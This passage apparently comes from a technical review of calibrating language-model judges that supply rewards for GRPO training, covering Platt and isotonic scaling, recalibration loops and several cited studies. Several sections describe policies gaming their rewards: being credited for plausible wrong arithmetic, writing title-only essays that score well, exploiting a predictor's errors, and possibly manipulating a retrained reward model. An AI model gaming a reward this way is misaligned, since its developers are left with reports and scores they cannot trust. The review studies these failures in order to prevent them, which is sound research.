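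Judges often favour an option because of where it appears in the list. GRPO would cancel this bias if it raised every score by the same amount, but it is more likely to act on the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which moves middling scores more than extreme ones. A bias of +0.8 in log-odds raises a score of 0.50 to 0.69, but a score of 0.95 only to 0.98. The gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.45 to 0.29, so the difference between the two answers' rewards shrinks too.

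The standard remedy is order averaging, which puts the question to the judge twice, with the options swapped the second time, and averages the two probabilities for "correct". In the example, the scores become 0.50 and 0.94, which restores nearly all of the gap. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that without averaging, an ordinary judge lost 5.4 points of accuracy on one reward-model benchmark and 8.8 on another. Averaging doubles the number of passes through the judge.

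### Fitting a curve to trusted labels

Platt scaling stretches and shifts the log-odds, then converts the result back to a probability:

$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\gamma x + \delta)}}, \qquad x = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Fitting finds the slope $\gamma$ and shift $\delta$ that make the observed labels most probable. A slope below 1 pulls overconfident scores towards the middle, and a negative shift lowers all of them.

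Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct. It sorts the labelled answers in increasing order of score and starts with their labels, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, it replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging neighbours until the values never decrease as the score rises.

The table shows both methods on ten hypothetical answers. The Platt fit has a slope of 1.16 and a shift of −1.74.

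| Judge's score | Correct? | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | no | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | no | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | no | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 0.85 | yes | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | no | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.92 | yes | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | yes | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.98 | yes | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| **Mean** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The judge's scores average 0.75, although only half the answers are correct. Platt scaling and isotonic regression both bring the average down to 0.50. With so few labels, isotonic regression gives the top three answers probabilities that are far too high. Platt scaling needs less data because it fits only two numbers, but it can't fit a relationship that isn't S-shaped.

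Now suppose a GRPO group contains four new answers with scores of 0.98, 0.92, 0.80 and 0.60. Under Dr. GRPO's rule, their advantages are:

| Judge's score | Uncalibrated | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | +0.16 | +0.35 | +0.33 |
| 0.92 | +0.10 | +0.15 | +0.33 |
| 0.80 | −0.03 | −0.13 | −0.33 |
| 0.60 | −0.23 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

Platt scaling mostly makes the update larger. Standard GRPO would cancel that increase through division and keep only the change in spacing between rewards. Isotonic regression gives the top two answers the same reward, so the policy no longer learns to prefer one over the other. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a study of judges for open-ended tasks, measures such ties as the share of answer pairs in a group that have equal rewards. If six of eight answers score 0.8 and the others 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. Drawing straight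 lines between the steps of the isotonic curve avoids most ties, as *MLPlatt* (2026) does in its calibration baseline for ranking models.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

*Causal Judge Evaluation*, by Landesberg and Narayan, uses isotonic regression to compare finished systems rather than to train one. It fits the curve to the small sample of oracle labels, then uses the calibrated judge to score everything else. Because merging neighbours doesn't change their total, the calibrated scores have the same mean as the oracle's labels. This makes a system's average score trustworthy, which is what an evaluator needs. GRPO benefits much less because it subtracts each group's mean.

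Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 chatbot prompts and five policies, with GPT-5 as the oracle. When the oracle labelled 5% of the answers, the calibrated judge ranked 99% of policy pairs correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Across all their settings, it ranked 94% of pairs correctly. Conventional 95% confidence intervals around the uncalibrated scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions.

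Their check for whether an old curve still fits a new policy is more relevant to training. An oracle labels a small sample of the new policy's answers, and the evaluator tests whether the labels differ from the calibrated scores on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new policy}}[\,y - r\,] = 0,$$

where $y$ is the oracle's label and $r$ the calibrated score. The curve passed for three ordinary variants of the original policy. For a policy designed to be unhelpful, the labels averaged 0.31 below the calibrated scores, so the test rejected the curve. GRPO produces a new policy at every step, and its developers could run the same test during training. With 100 yes/no labels, the standard error would be about 0.05, which is small enough to detect a shift of that size. The test looks only at the average, however, so it would miss overrated hacks if the judge underrated correct answers by the same total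 amount.

### Calibration that changes the ranking

If a calibration curve uses only the judge's score and never decreases, a wrong answer that the judge scored above a correct one will still get at least as high a probability. Changing their order requires information beyond that score.

Landesberg and Narayan offer a second version that also accounts for the answer's length. If the labels show that the judge overrates long answers, a long answer with a judge score of 0.90 can rank below a short one with 0.85 after calibration. This correction would affect GRPO, which compares the two answers directly.

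*TrustRoboReward* (2026) edits noisy scores to match the order given by trusted comparisons. It cleans the data used to train reward models for robots, where scores run from 1 to 5. Suppose three attempts deserve 2, 3 and 5, but their noisy scores are 4, 2 and 5. The comparisons show that the second attempt is better than the first, so isotonic regression replaces 4 and 2 with their average, 3. The total squared error falls from 5 to 1. *TrustRoboReward* proves that this edit never increases the squared error, provided the comparisons are right.

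A calibrator can also combine several scores. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for agents that operate computer programs by clicking and typing. The judge rates each attempt on seven scales, including progress towards the goal and the reliability of the evidence for success. A small regression model, fitted separately for evaluation and training, combines the seven ratings into one score. The reward also includes the average rating of the individual steps.

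Wan and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO in three kinds of software and compared this reward with the benchmark's own rule-based checks. Test success averaged 3.3 points higher with the judge's reward (standard error 1.15), even though the rule-based checks determined success. The rule-based reward did better on the training tasks. Since no run used the seven ratings without the fitted regression, the results don't show how much calibration contributed. Each kind of software also had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks.

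### Calibrated Decision Rewards

Agnihotri and Kapoor used the full recipe to train a policy. Their judge, FxAI-DM, is a Qwen model with about 26 billion parameters and an added output layer that assigns probabilities to a list of named options. It sees the problem and the policy's answer but no reference solution. They averaged its probabilities over both orders of the options and fitted a Platt curve to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models. The figure of "about a hundred labels" in the paper's abstract comes from separate tests on fixed data, where more labels brought little improvement.

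The fitted curve had a slope of 1.036 and a shift of −0.556, so it mainly lowered the scores. Four answers with raw scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10 would receive calibrated scores of 0.92, 0.85, 0.36 and 0.06. For this judge, calibration barely altered the training signal. Under Dr. GRPO, the four answers' advantages would change from +0.34, +0.29, −0.11 and −0.51 to +0.38, +0.30, −0.18 and −0.49.

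The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps on 5,584 competition problems, with 32 problems per step and eight answers per problem. The KL coefficient $\beta$ was 0.001. Only the reward differed between runs. One run used an ordinary judge with the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen backbone and the same prompt, and took the judge's probabilities from its next-word predictions. Another used coin flips, because some Qwen models improve even with random rewards. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column shows how often at least one of four attempts was correct.

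| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 85.2 |
| Random | 72.8 | 12.3 | 8.5 | 85.8 |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 88.4 |
| FxAI-DM | 76.8 | 16.5 | 10.8 | 88.4 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | 14.4 | 13.1 | 89.2 |

FxAI-DM raised MATH500 accuracy by 4.65 points, almost exactly as much as the answer key did, while random rewards added only 0.65. On the hardest MATH500 level, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 51.7%. Leaving out the eight MATH500 problems that also appeared in the calibration data did not change the gain.

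The ordinary judge added 3.35 points. It finished 1.30 points behind FxAI-DM, but that gap could easily be chance ($p = 0.16$), and halfway through training it was ahead, at 74.8% against 73.9%. This judge also had order averaging and its own Platt curve, so the comparison tests FxAI-DM's special output layer, not calibration. The experiment shows that a calibrated judge can train a policy about as well as an answer key, but not whether calibration made the difference, because no run used an uncalibrated judge.

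Agnihotri and Kapoor also compared both judges' scores with the answer key for all 25,600 answers the policy wrote during each run. AUC is the probability that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

| On the policy's own answers | FxAI-DM | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Mean reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

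The halved ECE overstates the improvement for training. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean reward and accuracy, so most of both judges' error was a general underestimate. GRPO cancels any underestimate shared by all the answers in a group. It does not cancel the part that falls mainly on correct answers, which reduces the difference in reward between correct and wrong answers. The ordinary judge undervalued correct answers by about twice as much as the other judge did.

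The ranking within groups affects what the policy learns more directly. When only one answer in eight was correct, FxAI-DM ranked it first 59.3% of the time and the ordinary judge 52.3%. But in 57% of all groups, the answers were all right or all wrong, so being better at ranking right answers above wrong ones has no effect. In these groups, standard GRPO would also magnify slight differences in score between equally good answers, because it divides by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO avoids this by dropping the division. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately, drops it for the same reason.

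### Hard problems and other subjects

In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the untrained policy solved at most three times in eight. Since many groups would contain no correct answer, they added partial credit. FxAI-DM estimated which of a solution's $n$ steps contained the first error, and the credit was the expected share of steps before it:

$$\text{progress} = q_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{n} q_k\,\frac{k-1}{n},$$

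where $q_0$ is the probability that there is no error and $q_k$ the probability that the first error is in step $k$. For a four-step solution with $q_0 = 0.1$, $q_3 = 0.6$ and $q_4 = 0.3$, the progress is 0.625.

As a check that the judge found real errors, the untrained policy restarted 800 failed solutions. It succeeded in 13.3% of attempts when it restarted just before the step that FxAI-DM had identified, but in only 6.9% when it restarted just after. Success did not drop in this way around randomly chosen steps.

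They tried the credit in two rewards. One used FxAI-DM alone and gave each answer $r + 0.5\,(1-r)\times\text{progress}$, where $r$ is the calibrated probability that the answer is correct. The other used the answer key to determine correctness, and gave correct answers 1 and wrong answers $0.5\times\text{progress}$. The table shows accuracy after 50 steps.

| Reward | MATH500 | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
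| No training | 72.2 | 44.8 |
| FxAI-DM alone | 74.1 | 48.9 |
| Answer key | 75.3 | 50.6 |
| Answer key with partial credit | 75.7 | 52.1 |

The differences among the three trained policies could be due to chance. However, only FxAI-DM also trailed the answer key on the training problems, and its probabilities there were clearly too high. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were.

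The calibration data offer a likely explanation. In those data, 36% of answers were correct. If a judge's scores for correct answers and for wrong answers stay the same but the share of correct answers changes, the calibrated odds have to change in proportion:

$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \frac{r}{1-r}\times\frac{0.17/0.83}{0.36/0.64} \approx 0.36\times\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

A reward of 0.50 should then fall to 0.27. Rewards were too low on the full set of training problems, most of which the policy could solve, as we would expect from the same reasoning.

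This is a general difficulty for GRPO, because each group comes from a single problem with its own success rate. A curve that is right on average will be overconfident on hard problems and underconfident on easy ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the curve with about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but they did not test this in training.

They did test how well the curves fitted to mathematics carry over to other subjects. The table shows ECE before and after applying them.

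| Subject | FxAI-DM, before | FxAI-DM, after | Ordinary judge, before | Ordinary judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| Following instructions | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Programming | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

In every subject, FxAI-DM's curve improved its scores, while the ordinary judge's curve made its scores worse. Even FxAI-DM remained overconfident about code. Only 74% of the programs it gave a raw score above 0.9 were correct, probably because a judge that reads a program without running it can miss a failure on an unusual input. Refitting the curve with 100 programming labels lowered the error from 0.142 to 0.090.

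All the training results come from one small policy, one subject and one run per reward. Testing the same checkpoint twice gave MATH500 scores almost a point apart. The judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, so the success may depend on the judge being much stronger than the policy. The authors' company, FuturixAI, also built FxAI-DM.

### A calibrated judge that the policy exploited

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026; a different Wang from the dark-room study) tested weaker judges. Wang fitted a Platt curve for each judge to answers from the starting policies, then froze the curves and trained with standard GRPO on school arithmetic, without a KL penalty. The judges saw no reference solution and answered with a single word. The table shows acceptance and accuracy on test problems, before training and after 150 steps, for six of the twelve combinations of policy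 and judge.

| Policy | Judge | Judge's AUC at the start | Answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.677 | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.808 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
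| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.873 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

None of the twelve combinations produced a clear gain in accuracy. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained 5.4 points with the same settings, so the judges caused its failure to improve. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with these exact rewards, but it did not collapse to 9% as it had under the weakest Qwen judge.

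The exploits looked like ordinary mistakes. In one accepted answer, which received a calibrated reward of 0.82, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Calibration could not have prevented this, because the Platt curve doesn't change the order of the answers, and AUC depends only on that order. AUC was also the better guide to how much a policy exploited its judge's errors. Across the twelve combinations, a higher AUC went with a lower share of newly accepted wrong answers late in training (rank correlation −0.69, with a wide 95% interval of −0.94 to −0.14).

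Wang also tested whether the slope of a judge's calibration curve could predict the damage in advance. The slope had looked better than AUC on the first eight combinations, but its predictions for three new judges had about twice the error. Three judges are too few to rule it out.

FxAI-DM, with an AUC of 0.956 during training, showed no sign of being exploited. The run was probably long enough for exploitation to appear if the judge had been as weak as Wang's, because the policies in Wang's study had begun to exploit their judges by about step 50 on average in every combination. It was too short to rule out slower hacking, since four of the six hacks in the CHERRL runs with planted biases began after step 100. The FxAI-DM run also differed from Wang's study in its policy, KL penalty and version of GRPO, so judge strength is only one possible reason for the different outcomes.

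### Labels and tuning sets

A calibrated judge also depends on the labels used to calibrate it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running systems that automatically rewrote prompts to raise a judge's score. These systems put judges under optimization pressure similar to that in GRPO, although they did not change a model's parameters.

One of the judges rated the quality of code on a five-point scale. After tuning on 15 code directories, it matched human engineers' ratings exactly on 80% of them. On the full set of 54 directories, it matched the labels on 28, or 51.9%. If 12 of those matches came from the tuning directories, agreement on the other 39 was only 41%. Overfitting could explain the drop, but so could a difference in the labels, because engineers had rated only the 15 tuning directories and a language model tuned to imitate them had labelled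 the rest. Either way, agreement on the tuning set was a poor guide to agreement elsewhere, so developers should measure calibration on labelled answers they did not use for fitting.

Agreement stayed between 43% and 46% over several rounds of rewriting the rubric. Making the judge write its reasons before its rating raised agreement to 51.9%. When the reward is read from a single word, the judge can't write its reasons first.

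In another case, a faulty prompt made the judge's replies unreadable, and the software silently replaced every rating with a 3. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points because the human ratings clustered near the middle of the scale. Like the judge that scores every answer 0.60 and has a perfect ECE, these constant ratings could not distinguish good answers from bad.

The trusted labels can be wrong too. A software bug recorded some contract clauses as compliant when human reviewers had found violations, which led the optimiser to delete correct tax rules from the prompt. Wrong labels can also distort fitted curves. If the top answer in the ten-answer example were mislabelled as wrong, isotonic regression would lower the reward for all three top answers from 1.00 to 0.67.

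Two other methods have names close to "oracle-guided reward calibration" but work differently. *OracleTSC* (Jacob et al., 2026) fine-tunes a language model to control traffic lights and stabilises training with an "oracle-informed" reward hurdle and a term for the model's uncertainty. *TRAC* (Wu, Tan and colleagues) is closer to judge calibration. It uses a stronger model as a teacher to reward individual tokens in GRPO, without assuming that the teacher is a perfect oracle. *TRAC* estimates how well the teacher handles the problem, how well it separates good attempts from bad ones and how confident it is about each token, rather than fitting a curve to labels. It uses these estimates to adjust the reward, which it then adds to the advantage.

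## Recalibrating the reward while the policy changes

A calibration fitted before training describes only the answers the policy was writing at the time. The earlier example with ordinary and persuasive wrong answers shows how it becomes inaccurate as the policy changes. The table gives the share of correct answers among those the judge accepts and among those it rejects. A perfectly calibrated reward would equal these shares at each point in training.

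| Amount of optimisation $T$ | Accepted answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Rewards of 0.60 and 0.05, fitted at the start and left unchanged, would keep pushing the policy towards acceptance until $T = 100$, where almost every accepted answer is wrong. A developer who refitted the rewards at $T = 7$ would find them equal and could stop there with 80% accuracy. Raising accuracy further would require a judge that ranks the current answers differently.

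*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the field, describes the problem as a distribution shift. The optimised policy produces a different distribution of answers from the one used to fit the reward, so a reward that fitted the original answers well may still predict poorly. *EvoRS* (2026) adds that the reward must still distinguish between the current policy's answers to the same prompt, which GRPO compares with one another.

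### The recalibration loop

The remedy is to repeat the calibration during training:

1. Sample answers from the current policy.
2. Have the oracle label some of them.
3. Update the judge or the reward with the new labels.
4. Train on the updated reward for a while, then start again.

Recalibrating the reward with human labels as the policy changes is the usual practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though *CARE* (2026) notes that it is slow and costly. The developer has to decide how often to update the reward, how many answers to label and which ones.

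A reward error that appears just after a recalibration can spread until the next one, so long intervals are risky. Small batches of labels can also miss a rare exploit. If 2% of answers use a shortcut, a random sample of 31 labeled answers has a 47% chance of including at least one that does, and a sample of 100 has an 87% chance.

The developer could instead label the answers that the judge rates highest, since those are the ones training is about to reinforce. This finds overrated answers faster but gives a biased sample of the judge's errors. Suppose the judge's errors average zero and are independent of true quality, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The top-rated of eight answers is then overrated by about 1.0 on average. Top-rated answers are therefore useful for correcting the judge, but measuring its average error requires a random sample.

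### Recalibrating a predictor of research results

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the loop on a task with a very expensive oracle. Their policy, Qwen3.8-27B, proposes changes to how a small language model is trained, such as a different optimiser or learning-rate schedule. The oracle is a real training run that measures how much the change improves the small model. One run can take 45 GPU-hours. The team estimates that checking all 25,600 proposals in a typical GRPO-style training run at that rate would cost over $16 million.

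LM2LM uses a predictor, GPT-6 Sol, as the judge. It reads a proposal together with records of past experiments and predicts the gain. The predictor's parameters never change. LM2LM recalibrates it by running some of the policy's current proposals and adding the results to the records in its prompt. The reward is the predicted gain, divided by a typical scale for the task and limited to between −6 and 6, with adjustments for invalid, repeated and unusual proposals. The optimiser is DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with advantages calculated as in Dr. GRPO.

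Lin and colleagues split the policy's true performance into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{real reward}] = \mathbb{E}[\text{predicted reward}] + \mathbb{E}[\text{real} - \text{predicted}].$$

Training raises only the first part, and recalibration tries to keep the second close to zero.

The predictor started with 100 real experiments. After steps 16, 40 and 64, the team ran 31, 38 and 31 highly rated proposals, spread across tasks. By step 96, the policy had generated about 25,000 proposals, and the team had tested only 100 of them. In a longer run, a fourth round added 36 experiments after step 96, bringing the total to 236, including the initial 100.

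With the initial records alone, predicted reward exceeded real reward by about 2.0 at step 96. With recalibration, the gap was 0.85 at step 96 and 0.17 at step 128, after the fourth round.

For GRPO, the ranking of proposals within a group matters more than this average gap. The team scored the proposals from the recalibrated run twice, once with the initial records and once with the latest. The table shows how often the predictor ranked two proposals for the same task in the right order, where guessing would give 0.50.

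| Step | Initial records | Latest records |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 128 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The new records restored a useful but far from perfect ranking. Lin and colleagues contrast their method with WMRL, which fits a never-decreasing curve to real results at every training step and so can't correct the ranking.

Recalibration corrected one of the predictor's errors. The policy often proposed changing the number of tokens per optimiser update in NanoChat, a family of small models. The initial records contained no example of this change, and the predictor gave it rewards of +0.7 to +1.25, while the real reward on test tasks was about −1.46. Without recalibration, the share of NanoChat proposals that used the change grew from 30% to 79% by step 64. In the recalibrated run, seven such proposals were tested in the first round, and five made the model worse. The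 predictor then gave the change a reward of −1.66, and the share of proposals that used it fell to 8%.

### What the extra labels bought

Three versions of the experiment used 200 real runs each and differed only in how the team chose the second 100 runs. The table shows the average real gain, in thousandths of a bit per byte, on held-out tasks with ordinary left-to-right language models. Bits per byte measure how well a model predicts text.

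| Second hundred experiments | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Random records, added before training | 14.76 |
| Random proposals from the current policy | 10.84 |
| Top-rated proposals from the current policy | 17.06 |

Recalibrating on top-rated proposals beat running the same number of experiments in advance by only 2.3 units. Recalibrating on random proposals did worse than not recalibrating at all. Lin and colleagues attribute part of this to a single experiment, in which an unusual replacement for local attention happened to improve performance on one training task by 1.43%. The predictor began to reward this replacement, and by step 96 it appeared in 53% of the policy's proposals for test tasks in that model family, where it lowered performance by 16.4 units on average. One unrepresentative label can therefore harm training when the judge generalises from few examples.

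The recalibrated policy also beat much stronger models. On the same tasks, GPT-6 Sol's proposals gained 6.51 units on average, or 6.15 when given 300 past experiments to read, while the untrained Qwen policy's proposals lost 7.94. Much of LM2LM's lead comes from one model family, Qwen3. Without it, LM2LM's average gain is 4.42, against at most 3.09 for the alternatives. On NanoChat, LM2LM's proposals still made models slightly worse.

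Generating the data up to step 96 cost about $40,000. At the prices Lin and colleagues list, about $39,000 of this went to real experiments and less than $1,000 to the predictions. Training the policy cost another $16,000. The oracle's price therefore determines how often such a loop can run. With unit tests or an answer key as the oracle, a developer could label every answer and would hardly need a judge.

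### When the policy shapes the judge's training data

Many developers retrain the reward model's parameters instead of adding records to a prompt. The policy then influences its own future reward, because its answers become the reward model's training data. Gauthier and colleagues analyse this feedback. Let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the reward model's parameters after it has trained on answers from a policy with parameters $\theta$. If $F(\theta)$ is the policy's objective under that retrained reward model, the chain rule gives

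$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}.$$

The first term is the ordinary policy update, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second is the steering term, the effect of the policy's answers on its future reward. Standard methods leave out the steering term, so the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. By the time retraining has corrected one error in the reward model, the policy may be exploiting another. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse.

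Their correction, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), puts an approximation of the steering term back. If the reward model trains on squared error, and $U$ is the oracle's score for an answer, the corrected reward is

$$r' = r - \gamma\,(r-U)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2.$$

The squared gradient measures how strongly training on the answer would change its score, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. If $\gamma\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2$ is 0.5, an answer scored 0.90 that deserves 0.40 drops to 0.65, below an accurately scored answer at 0.70. The correction can therefore change the ranking of answers, as GRPO would require.

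The exact steering term also favours answers that lead the retrained reward model to give other answers higher scores, which could encourage the policy to manipulate the reward model. The approximation avoids this by including only an answer's effect on its own score.

The formula needs the oracle's score for every candidate answer. If $\gamma\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2$ is 1, the corrected reward is $U$, so this version of FPO partly replaces the reward model with the oracle. A second version, called lookahead, uses the reward model's last update to estimate the error. If the update lowered an answer's score, the answer was probably overrated and may still be.

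Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a one-billion-parameter Llama policy, with a frozen copy of the same model as the oracle. The oracle scored each answer by the probability it assigned to the text, which is a weak stand-in for human judgment. Each of 500 iterations used one prompt and eight candidate answers of at most 32 tokens. They trained the policy to imitate the highest-scoring candidate instead of using GRPO. They then trained only the last layer of the reward model, using the oracle's preference between that candidate and a reference answer.

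A separate judge, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies on 817 questions that test truthfulness.

| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with oracle scores vs. standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Lookahead FPO vs. standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 |
| FPO with oracle scores vs. lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 |

The version with oracle scores won clearly, but it used the oracle's judgments of all eight candidates, while standard training used its judgment of only the selected one. Lookahead is the fairer comparison, and its advantage was small ($p = 0.03$ in a one-sided test). Each method had a single training run. All three policies scored about 49% on a general knowledge test, so the standard policy had not lost its general ability.

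In a simpler simulation without a language model, Gauthier and colleagues found two ordinary remedies for alignment collapse. Widening the reward model's layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated it. Keeping all past training data let standard training approach the best solution, but keeping only the latest 500 examples did not reliably help. LM2LM also keeps every past result, which makes it harder for the policy to return to an error that an earlier round corrected.

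### Rewriting the judge's rubric

Rewriting the rubric can change how a judge scores answers without retraining the judge. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park et al., 2025) introduced Meta Policy Optimization (MPO), in which a second language model rewrites the rubric during training. This model reads a sample of recent answers, their scores and the current rubric, and looks for scoring errors and loopholes. It then proposes changes and merges them into one new rubric. Kim, Park and colleagues trained with PPO but expect the method to work with GRPO too.

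Kim and colleagues used the method to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy to write essays, with 40 rewrites over about 26,000 prompts. GPT-4o compared the resulting essays in pairs. The table gives Elo ratings, where a higher number means more wins. They calculated the ratings separately for each judge size, so ratings are comparable only within a column.

| Rubric | 32-billion judge | 72-billion judge |
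|---|---|---|
| Rewritten during training | 1168 | 1244 |
| Basic rubric, fixed | 984 | 1111 |
| Expert rubric, fixed | 1084 | 706 |
| No training | 794 | 889 |

The policy collapsed with the larger judge and the fixed expert rubric. It often wrote only a title, which the judge often scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Two more runs with the same settings also failed. The runs with changing rubrics also sometimes produced title-only essays, but the second model detected them and changed the rubric.

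MPO also beat a rubric that people had refined over more than 60 training runs. With the larger judge, MPO had a rating of 1064 and the refined rubric had 1003. On competition mathematics, where scoring depends on details of each problem, MPO improved on the initial rubric by only 1.6 percentage points.

Rewriting the rubric during training makes training curves hard to interpret. The same essays earned a smaller share of the available points under later rubrics, which had higher point totals. Under Dr. GRPO, these higher totals would also make the updates larger.

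MPO has no oracle for essays, because the second model is another language model and sometimes the same one as the judge. The second model can detect an essay that consists only of a title, but it may well accept the plausible arithmetic errors that several judges accepted in Zhou's experiments. MPO updates the judge on current answers, but those updates may be wrong.

Newer methods make narrower changes. *CARE* rewrites a criterion if it has a loophole, and adds a constraint if the rubric misses a new exploit. Dynalize, from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), leaves a learned reward model unchanged. A separate language model periodically reads the policy's answers and their scores, looks for bad behaviour that the reward model seems to reward, and writes penalties for it. A judge then applies the penalties to each new answer. The search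 runs alongside training and doesn't delay it.

### One model as policy and judge

A fixed judge may also fall behind a policy that keeps improving. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, address this by training one model to do both jobs with GRPO. Each batch mixes three kinds of task. On mathematics and programming problems, exact checks provide the reward. On open-ended prompts, the model writes eight answers and then scores them itself. On the third kind of task, it scores existing answers that already have a trusted ranking, and earns a reward for agreeing with it. The measure of agreement is Kendall's $\tau$:

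$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Four answers form six pairs, so a ranking with one pair reversed receives $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67. For the first 100 steps, the model trains only on tasks with a trusted reward, then begins to score its own open-ended answers.

Starting from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, URPO scored 44.8 on an instruction-following test, compared with 42.2 for GRPO with a separate judge and 41.6 for the untrained model. On mathematics tests, URPO averaged 35.7 and GRPO with the separate judge averaged 32.7. Most of the mathematics gain doesn't depend on self-scoring, since a version without open-ended prompts averaged 35.0. With Qwen3-8B, the two methods scored about the same on mathematics.

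The model needed the trusted rankings to judge well. On RewardBench, which tests how well judges identify the better answer, a model trained without them scored only 62.4, while the separate judge scored 83.6. The 85.2 in the paper's abstract comes from a version that never scored its own open-ended answers. Lu and colleagues give no RewardBench score for the full mixture, so it is unclear how good a judge the final model was.

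URPO's trusted rankings come from existing datasets rather than new labels on the policy's answers. They help maintain the model's ability to judge, but they can't reveal exploits that the datasets don't contain. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) updates a separate reward model on more current material. Its policy extracts evidence from long documents before answering, and the reward model scores that evidence. The method then fine-tunes the reward model on scored examples that are consistent with the outcome. This needs no human labels during training, but it requires tasks whose outcomes a program can check.

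### Avoiding answers where the reward is unreliable

When new labels are unavailable, a developer can try to keep the old reward useful for longer. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes an early attempt, MetaRM. Before each ordinary update on the original human comparisons, MetaRM adjusts the reward model to widen the differences between its scores for the current policy's answers. This preserves the spread of scores that GRPO needs, but there are no labels to show which of the new answers should score higher.

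Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward alone and change the policy's update. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in the policy makes a large difference to its score. An answer that earns full marks only because of some odd formatting is an example. If true quality changes gradually between similar answers, a sudden jump in the judge's score is likely to be an error. Their method therefore penalises steep gradients:

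$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert^2.$$

The functions $J = 1 - x^2$ and $J = 1 - 10x^2$ each have a single parameter and peak at the same height. At a distance of 0.1 from the top, the squared gradient is 0.04 on the broad peak and 4 on the sharp one, so the penalty is 100 times as large on the sharp peak.

To apply the penalty, the software calculates the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it and calculates the gradient again on the same answers. In one experiment, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the added time hardly matters.

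Ackermann and colleagues used the Dr. GRPO update to train small Qwen2.5 models on school arithmetic. The judge, another Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, had access to the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

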